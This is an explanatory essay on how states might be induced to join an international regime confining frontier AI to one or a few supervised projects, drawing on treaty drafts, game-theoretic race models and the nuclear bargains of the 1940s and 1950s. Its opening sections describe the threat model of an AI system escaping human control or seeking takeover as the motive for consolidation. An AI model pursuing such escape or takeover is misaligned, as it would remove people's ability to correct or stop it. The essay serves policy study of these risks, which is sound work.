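# What could persuade outside states to join a regime that consolidates frontier AI development

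## What would a consolidation regime ask of states outside it?

A consolidation regime is an international arrangement that would confine the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to one or a few supervised projects. Its members would commit not to run any others. No such regime exists as of late 2026, but researchers have sketched several in enough detail to show what a government would be signing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest version, in which one secure institution would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and everyone else would be under a moratorium. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation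 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would bar everyone from training frontier systems, possibly for decades. This would halt frontier development rather than consolidate it, but the draft makes most of the same demands on members and spells them out more fully.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this, and none of the three agreements below limits who may train a frontier model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a voluntary accord between the US president and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners declared that they would protect the supply chains behind AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed on a safety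 channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Why some people want fewer frontier projects

Engineers mostly learn by failing and trying again. The case for consolidation starts from the fear that this will stop working once an AI system is powerful enough to escape human control. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* describes the worry that builders would get no second chance if they had failed to stop such a system from wanting to take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the "first critical try" central to his argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He thought people would have neither a hundred years nor unlimited retries to solve alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He did not claim that the problem would defeat people who had both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies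 the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that a project should gather evidence early on how hard alignment is, and be able to halt if the evidence turns bad, because a loss of control would be irreversible.

If a single error by any developer could be fatal, the risk depends partly on how many developers could make one. Suppose that each project had an independent one-in-ten chance of such an error. The chance of at least one error would be 10% with one project, 27% with three and 41% with five. These figures are only an illustration. They overstate the effect of numbers to the extent that developers copy one another's methods and would fail together, and understate it to the extent that competition makes each project more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the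 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition does this because developers who fear being overtaken spend less time and money on safety. They add that the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone, and they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Many people in the field reject the premise or hold a weaker form of it. Some point out that developers first make many non-critical tries on weaker systems and learn from them, and argue that no single release has to be perfect if capabilities rise gradually. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes researchers who have become much more relaxed, among them David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from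 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself concludes that some of the biggest problems remain. We can ask what would bring states into a consolidation regime without settling this dispute, if we take as given that the regime's purpose is to reduce the number of attempts that could go irreversibly wrong. But a government that thinks the danger is small will place little value on the safety it gets from joining, and will want more of something else in return.

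### What joining would cost a state

The most direct requirement is a limit on how much computation can go into training a model. Hausenloy and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. Hausenloy and colleagues would let only the consortium exceed it, while Scher and colleagues would let nobody exceed it and would require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so a new training run on the scale of either would be illegal.

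A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three a year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, and would check that members comply through interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A state that joins would therefore accept either a falling limit on what it may build or a limit on what its scientists may study. Limits on research are unusual outside nuclear and chemical weapons, and the MIRI draft concedes that they are normally a bad idea.

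Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, because the United States and China would not trust each other's claims and software alone cannot yet show what a distant chip is doing. They admit that this access could leak sensitive information, so a government whose military or intelligence services rent space in the same data centres has reason to object.

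Chip controls would affect more than frontier developers. The MIRI draft would require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a mid-sized company could afford. Members would also have to find the chips already on their territory, track new ones from the factory, and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The export ban would only mean paperwork for most governments, but states whose economies depend partly on selling these goods would lose customers.

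The remaining drawback for members is dependence, which is a greater concern under a single project than under a general halt. A single project would have the systems that members had given up, whereas under a halt nobody would, and the technology has military uses. Rendall and colleagues survey fears that advanced AI could cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to work. A defence ministry that is unsure who is right may still dislike relying on another country's goodwill to keep its deterrent.

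A right to leave softens this somewhat. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to insist on one because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields of policy. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build. The recommendation comes from a scenario in which members still train models up to a limit. A right to leave would be much less useful to a state that had closed its only frontier programme and seen the staff disperse.

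### Four kinds of outside state

These burdens fall much more heavily on some states than on others, and states also differ in their power to spoil the regime by refusing to join. Outside states can be divided into four overlapping groups, according to what each could withhold.

A rival state has a frontier programme of its own and competes for power with the regime's leading member. The rival is China if the United States leads the regime, or the United States if a coalition without it leads. A rival can refuse to restrain its own programme, and the effect would show quickly. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a purely American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China might not use that time to race, since Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to reach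 superintelligence first. But the regime's members could hardly rely on that, because a rival that is not racing today could start later.

Middle powers such as Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates have money, talent, energy or supply-chain leverage but no leading frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a narrower definition that highlights their inability to regulate a model at the point of creation, since they have no frontier developer at home. Their markets and rules still give them some influence over how companies deploy it. They could withhold capital, researchers, electricity and customers, or eventually use these resources for a programme of their own, alone or together. Scher and colleagues guess that a pact between the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before the next developer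 caught up. Middle powers would therefore threaten the regime more slowly than a rival would, but they still matter because the regime might have to last decades.

A few places control chokepoints in the supply chain for advanced chips, steps that others cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. South Korean companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. These governments could deny supplies to the regime's own project, though that would be drastic and expensive for them. It would be easier to keep selling to outsiders, and the regime's export controls would then fail whatever its members did. The United States has been courting several of these governments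 on related matters. Japan and South Korea signed the November declaration, which VOA describes as including joint work against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the Dutch were expected to follow. Taiwan is not listed as a signatory.

Finally, some states have little capacity to develop frontier AI but do have land, power and a government willing to host data centres. Their leverage comes from their legal authority over those data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that each member require cloud companies on its territory to block training runs above the limit. A state that has not joined would have no such obligation, so a foreign developer could rent computing power there for training runs it may not carry out at home. The American government already treats this as a gap. Head Topics' *Trump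 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries. (Singapore fits the description of these states less well, since it has far more money and expertise and also counts as a middle power.) A single host matters a good deal unless members control the chips.

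### What the members could offer, and what they could threaten

An inducement is a benefit that members offer a state if it joins and complies. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The familiar precedents are Atoms for Peace in the 1950s and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology alongside limits on military use.

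A non-party penalty is a cost that members impose on a state for staying outside. Hausenloy and colleagues propose banning exports of AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to states that have not signed. Such penalties can be hard to distinguish from inducements. Cutting outsiders off from chips they can now buy freely is a penalty. If states already need a licence to buy chips, waiving that requirement for members looks more like an inducement, although it leaves the same gap between members and outsiders.

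Whether either is large enough depends on a state's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it does not join. That includes its own programme, offers from rival powers and whatever it can buy or get for free. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling. A ministry that can already run a decent model on its own machines will not give up much for a discount on a better one.

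The benefits come in two kinds. Benefit sharing gives others access to AI's gains without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium's first products to be scientific, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more member. Power sharing gives others control, technology or security capabilities that do change the balance. The clearest case is handing over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's permission. Giving others a veto over the release of new systems would also be a form of power sharing.

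The boundary between benefit sharing and power-sharing is blurred. A very large, irrevocable payment begins to shift power, while a subscription that the provider can cut off tomorrow barely does, and may even make the recipient more dependent on the provider. Clare and colleagues list such dependence among the drawbacks of some sharing schemes. They also use "benefit sharing" more broadly, to include computing power and expertise that a country could use to develop its own AI, much of which would count as power-sharing in the sense given here.

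By joining, a state without a frontier programme mainly gives up the possibility of developing one, and cheap access to models or medicines might be a fair return. A rival gives up military potential that it already has or expects to have. It would probably ask for some form of power in exchange, and power is what the leading member has most reason to keep.

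## When does a state gain more by joining than by staying outside?

An offer that would satisfy a small state may be worth far too little to a rival, so it helps to write down what each would have to weigh. A state gains by joining if

qB + dL + P > M + C

B is the value of what the members promise, beyond what the state could get anyway, and q is the probability that they keep the promise. L is what the state would lose in an AI catastrophe, and d is how much its joining lowers the probability of one. P is the penalty it avoids by joining. On the other side, M is the value of the programme it gives up, and C is the burden of complying with inspections and limits on chips. This participation condition is a way to organise the gains and losses, made for this reference, and is not a published model. Nobody has measured its terms, and the numbers below are in arbitrary units.

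Suppose a small state values the promised benefits at 10, the prospect of its own programme at 5 and the burden of compliance at 2. Its decision hardly affects the risk of catastrophe and the members threaten no penalty, so d and P are near zero. A rival values the benefits at 60, its programme at 100 and the burden of compliance at 10. It would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and joining would lower the probability of one by five percentage points.

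| State | q | qB | dL | P | Value of joining | M + C | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Small state | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Rival | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 110 | No |
| Rival | 0.8 | 48 | 50 | 0 | 98 | 110 | No |
| Rival | 0.8 | 48 | 50 | 20 | 118 | 110 | Yes |

The small state joins if it thinks the promise has a better than 70% chance of being kept. If it puts that chance at 60% (q = 0.6), the members could still persuade it to join by raising the offer from 10 to 12, or by keeping the offer at 10 and making it harder to withdraw.

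Trust alone would not persuade the rival to join. Even if it were certain that the members would keep their word, both sides of the condition would equal 110, so it would have no reason to prefer joining. The members would have to offer more, threaten a penalty or convince it that AI is more dangerous than it thinks. If a government believed that there were two frontier projects, its own and the leader's, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, it would expect closing one to cut the total risk from 9.75% to 5%, or by roughly five percentage points. If it put each project's chance at one in ten, it would expect the total to fall from 19% to 10%. Its dL would then be 90, and at q = 0.8 it would join without any penalty (138 against 110).

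The condition is simplified because it treats a promise as either kept or broken and treats its terms as independent. By the time its partners break their word, a state may have dismantled the programme it would need to fall back on. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could also break promises without facing consequences, so q may be lowest when B is largest.

### Why safety alone brings in few members

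A state can fear an AI catastrophe and still have little reason to join a regime that prevents one, because if other states make AI development safer, it benefits whether or not it joins. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Whiteside (2009), in a review of the book *Why Cooperate*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light is available to every ship and is not used up when one ship relies on it. A state free-rides if it enjoys the safety without accepting the regime's restraints.

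The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that many international environmental problems resemble the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all contributed. A government can force its own citizens to pay for a lighthouse, but no third party can force states to keep a treaty. The treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that its members have their own reasons to stay in and comply. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies this theory to infectious disease, describes one such reason. The members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves loses some of what the others were providing. The group is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain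 by joining.

How many states can cooperate depends on the problem. Barrett (1994) found in two models that such agreements do little good when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but found that this number can be below three or as high as 200. Few states can run a frontier AI project today, which should help. But Barrett (1999) warns that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. Deterring states that are strongly tempted to free-ride takes harsh punishment, which usually hurts the states that impose it, as a ban on chip exports would.

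A standard reply to this pessimism is that patient players who repeat a game indefinitely can sustain almost any level of cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Barrett answers that this result assumes the players never renegotiate, whereas states often renegotiate treaties. After a violation, the members may find that they would all do better by forgiving it than by carrying out a punishment that hurts them too. If players can renegotiate, a treaty among three or more of them may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

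Free-riding can persist even when every country with a stake in a problem joins a treaty, since they may join because it requires so little of them. A consolidation regime with a very high compute ceiling, for example, could attract many members without closing any projects. Barrett also thinks it is harder to keep states in a treaty than to keep members compliant. A member's worst credible violation is to act as if it had never joined, so a punishment strong enough to prevent departures will also deter smaller violations. But this only works for violations that other members can detect, and they may not detect a secret training run.

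Barrett is just as cautious about paying states to join. If cooperation produces a net gain overall, some set of payments would leave every country better off. But nobody can enforce the promise to pay, and Barrett concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, rich countries paid poor ones to take part, and non-members faced the threat of trade restrictions. In his account, the payments changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to keep paying. In the participation condition, raising B therefore achieves little unless q stays high.

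Catastrophes can be an exception, because free-riding is a poor strategy when everyone knows the exact threshold for disaster. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) illustrates this with a game from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players start with €40 each. If they contribute less than €120 in total, each player has a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Ten groups of students played without being allowed to communicate, and only five groups reached the target.

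Barrett blames the lack of communication between players. If they could sign a treaty, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one refused to sign, the other five would do best to contribute €84 together, keeping €23.20 each, and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36. The outsider could do no better than pay and keep €4, because holding on to its €40 would carry a 90% chance of losing everything. Players can foresee this, so they will sign. In the participation condition, d is large for every player because the group fails without each one's money.

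But Barrett also finds that this coordination normally collapses when countries are unsure where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes hardly any difference. AI looks much more like the case with an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how many frontier projects would be too many or how capable a system would have to be to escape control. Each government can tell itself that its own project will not be the fatal one. If Barrett's result carries over to AI, evidence about where the danger begins would help a regime more than further warnings about how bad the outcome would be.

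Barrett's account of free-riding in climate agreements may not fully apply to frontier AI. The countries in his model are identical, whereas a rival that runs one of two or three frontier programmes contributes much more to the risk than one emitter among 190 does. Free-riding therefore better explains why small states might stay out than why a rival would refuse to join. A rival is more likely to hold back because it lacks assurance that others will also act, a problem Barrett describes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*. A rival that closes its programme while a third state keeps one ends up militarily weaker and less safe than it hoped.

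### When the leader gains more than the rival

The participation condition counts only a state's own gains and losses. A rival may also care about what the leader gains, and may reject a deal that would make it richer if the leader would gain even more. It may fear that the leader could later turn its larger share into weapons or leverage. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

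In the last row of the table above, the rival gains 8 units by joining. Suppose that its departure from the race is worth 40 units to the leader, which then gains 32 more than the rival. The rival will refuse if it counts each unit of that difference as a loss of more than a quarter of a unit. Now suppose that the leader hands over another 10 units, which it cannot take back. The rival then gains 18 and the leader 30, so the rival will accept unless it counts each unit of the remaining difference of 12 as a loss of more than one and a half units. A transfer from the leader's own share narrows the difference by twice its size, because it raises the rival's gain and also lowers the leader's, which makes the leader reluctant to offer it.

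We should not count the same fear twice. If the rival's figure of 100 for its programme includes the military danger of falling behind, much of the rival's concern for relative gains is already counted in M. That concern also varies a lot between pairs of states. A small state that has never thought of itself as competing with the United States may not mind if the United States gains most, though it might mind if a hostile neighbour did.

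A state that is behind the leader may show some restraint without any deal, as long as relations between them are not too bad. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

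### Paying a laggard with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, comes closest to a formal model of an offer to a rival. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. Stafford and Trager ask when the leader in a technology race would share its technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out.

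The game has two states, each with a stock of knowledge about ordinary AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. At the end of the round, whichever state is ahead can share some of its knowledge with the other. The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI. Neither state knows how far away that is, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of reaching it. In every round after that, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed.

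Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing in the round when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the pact ends permanently and both act as they would without a deal. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology and avoids the cost of research, while the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

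Such a deal is sometimes easiest when the laggard is far behind. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up even if it gets nothing, and if failures are harmful enough, the leader will share with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. But when ordinary discoveries are worth more, a laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a leader with a large lead has no reason to share in order to stop it. The pact can then work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. They derived the conditions for it partly by numerical computation, so the result is less general than a fully proved one.

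In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. If the loser's loss after the breakthrough is reduced from four times the cost of a round of research to the cost of one round, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would then give up the race at any distance, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to compensate it for doing so. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, at least in this range.

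More valuable ordinary AI has the opposite effect. It makes both states more tempted to break the pact, and above a certain value no gap is suitable. If that is right, AI's commercial success makes this bargain harder to strike, and a leader that waits for a better moment may miss its chance.

Stafford and Trager find that paying the laggard to stop can work, and that in some cases only cash works. The laggard also falls further behind, which makes it less likely to rejoin the race if something unexpected happens. But once it is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume research just before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. By this reasoning the deal unravels back to the first round and neither side signs. This happens when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Sharing knowledge avoids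 the problem because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. This ability keeps q high, so a pact that removed it would need some other guarantee.

Stafford and Trager mention in passing that the leader could also offer access to a model run on its own computers. This would probably work more like cash, because the laggard could use the technology but would not learn how to build it.

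A pact to share discoveries does not require perfect monitoring. In one version of the game, the laggard can do research in secret, though a failure would expose it. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others, such as when failures are very damaging or the breakthrough is many rounds away, secret research is not worthwhile. In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work for a while, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share when a transfer is due. The pact then collapses because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

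Stafford and Trager say they omit many factors, including additional states, war, sabotage, the choice between speed and safety, and the welfare of countries outside the deal. They also do not specify how to measure a unit of knowledge, so we cannot tell from an estimate of the American lead in months, such as Finke's, whether the gap is one, two or ten discoveries.

A more serious omission for a consolidation regime is the risk that the breakthrough itself goes wrong, which is the fear behind consolidation. In the game, all the danger comes from failures in ordinary research. Adding the missing risk would give both states another reason to avoid a race, but it would also make the laggard less willing to leave the most dangerous step to the leader. The pact doesn't give the laggard a say in how the leader takes that step, or any compensation afterwards beyond the knowledge it has already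 received.

### How many racers, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of the final step. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

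Every team in the model values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The parameter e is called enmity, and its role is similar to that of a concern for relative gains. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and regards another team's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level.

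In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Let s be the teams' safety level, e their enmity, n the number of teams, and μ the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or their enmity increases.

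Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

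Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every column, and halving enmity lowers it wherever it was above zero. The paper therefore suggests merging teams, sharing technology and running joint projects. In its model only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the extra chance of a fatal mistake from each additional project.

Closing a project usually reduces the danger in this model, but it may not when teams know only their own capability. In that case, mainly the weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%).

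The result about information is more awkward for a regime that relies on inspections. In this model, ignorance of teams' capabilities is never less safe than knowledge of them, and at maximum enmity, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge. A team that learns a competitor is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. At low enmity and low μ, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

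Stafford and Trager object that this depends on a race that happens only once, in which a slightly higher score is certain to win everything. In a race that unfolds over time, states also need information to tell whether others are keeping an agreement. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk. The 2024 version explains that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Inspections might therefore reduce risk when one state is clearly ahead but increase it when the race is close.

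The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot drop out, accept a payment or sign agreements. Their capabilities never change, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. The model can therefore suggest how much safer the remaining teams would be if one left, but not what they would have to pay it to leave. Stafford and Trager's model includes a price, but only for two states. If a regime tried to buy out several programmes, each government might hold out for a better offer while it waited for the others to close theirs first, and neither model accounts for this.

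## What did the nuclear bargains offer in return for restraint?

Nobody has yet offered a rival an AI pact like Stafford and Trager's, but the United States made several similar offers for nuclear technology. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority own every activity that could lead to a bomb, and that the United States eventually give up its own arsenal. From 1953 it offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 then combined civilian help with a ban on new nuclear-armed states. The 1946 plan is the closest precedent for offering consolidation to a rival, because its success depended on the Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb.

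### An international owner for the dangerous work

Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked out the American plan in early 1946 in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two officials who oversaw it. The report first rejected the obvious solution, a treaty that banned the bomb and sent inspectors to enforce it. The same mines and reactors can serve peaceful or military ends, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner of a lawful plant intended.

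The consultants proposed instead making the activity itself illegal for everyone except one international body, so that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." If only that body may mine uranium, finding anyone else's mine is enough to prove a violation, whatever its purpose.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium. The authority would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that make bomb material, and it would do its own research on atomic explosives so that it always knew more than any state about what was dangerous. States would keep the safer work under licence, including running research reactors, producing radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and eventually operating power stations on fuel leased from the authority.

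The authority would also spread its plants among countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but this would alert the others, who could seize the plants on theirs in response. Members would therefore keep some ability to rearm if the arrangement collapsed, much like the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model.

The distinction between safe and dangerous work depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants thought that the authority could mix in other isotopes so that nobody could use the fuel in a bomb without a large plant to remove them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it has not proved workable since. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to own the power stations as well or leave potential bomb material under national control.

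### Who would have to move first

The consultants fixed only part of the timetable. The authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, because everything else depended on that. The United States would then transfer its bombs, the Los Alamos laboratory and the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford on a schedule that governments still had to negotiate. It would also release its knowledge in steps, starting with enough theory for other delegations to understand the proposal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that this gave the United States an advantage. Its facilities would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down it would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

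President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the idea of an international owner but left more of the industry in private hands. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of control was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators.

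He also insisted that no state should be able to veto those punishments. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action against itself. Baruch argued that there would be no time for vetoes, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Many people thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic." Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued that it was also pointless, since the other members could respond to a serious violation however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace, and add that Baruch could hardly drop the clause after telling the American public so often that it was vital.

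The order of steps mattered more. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey at the start, when the United States had given up very little and could still walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto." Wallace compared it to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

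Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

### Why Moscow refused, and whether Washington meant it

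The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals ten to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines Stalin's correspondence from these months. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. After a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether, Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection.

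Holloway does not think this shows that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin had begun in August 1945 a crash programme to build the bomb, and he wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The participation condition suggests two ways to read the refusal. If Moscow objected mainly to the order of steps, then q was the problem, and a plan in which both sides gave something up at each stage might have done better. If Stalin wanted a bomb on almost any terms, then M was higher than anything Washington could have offered. Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards the second reading. They think failure was overdetermined, and find it hard to imagine inspections that would have told Washington enough without Moscow seeing them as a threat to its existence.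 They also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They suggest that a bargain might have been easier to find if the two countries had had equal military power.

Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The consultants almost certainly believed in their plan, but Baruch's motives are less clear. Drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, Zaidi and Dafoe describe a mixture of motives that included vanity, and they suggest that Baruch may also have wanted to limit American losses if the Soviet Union cheated. They contrast this with the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy." They judge that the administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, as Moscow did.

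An official American history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, is more sympathetic. It explains that the United States was rapidly demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. This is compatible with much of the harsher account, since Baruch's team could have sincerely wanted a deal that required the United States to give up almost nothing, then lost interest once the Soviet Union rejected it.

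American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. A country that expects to stay ahead for many years will see little reason to offer much in return for a rival's restraint, and by the time it learns otherwise, the rival has less reason to accept.

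### Atoms for Peace

In an address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, each contribute some of it to a pool under a new international agency. He did not ask any country with the bomb, which by then included Britain, to give it up. The agency would guard the pool and distribute the material for use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation, especially in places short of power. Contributed material would no longer be available for bombs. Eisenhower thought that contributions could begin small, without the worldwide inspection system over which earlier talks had stalled.

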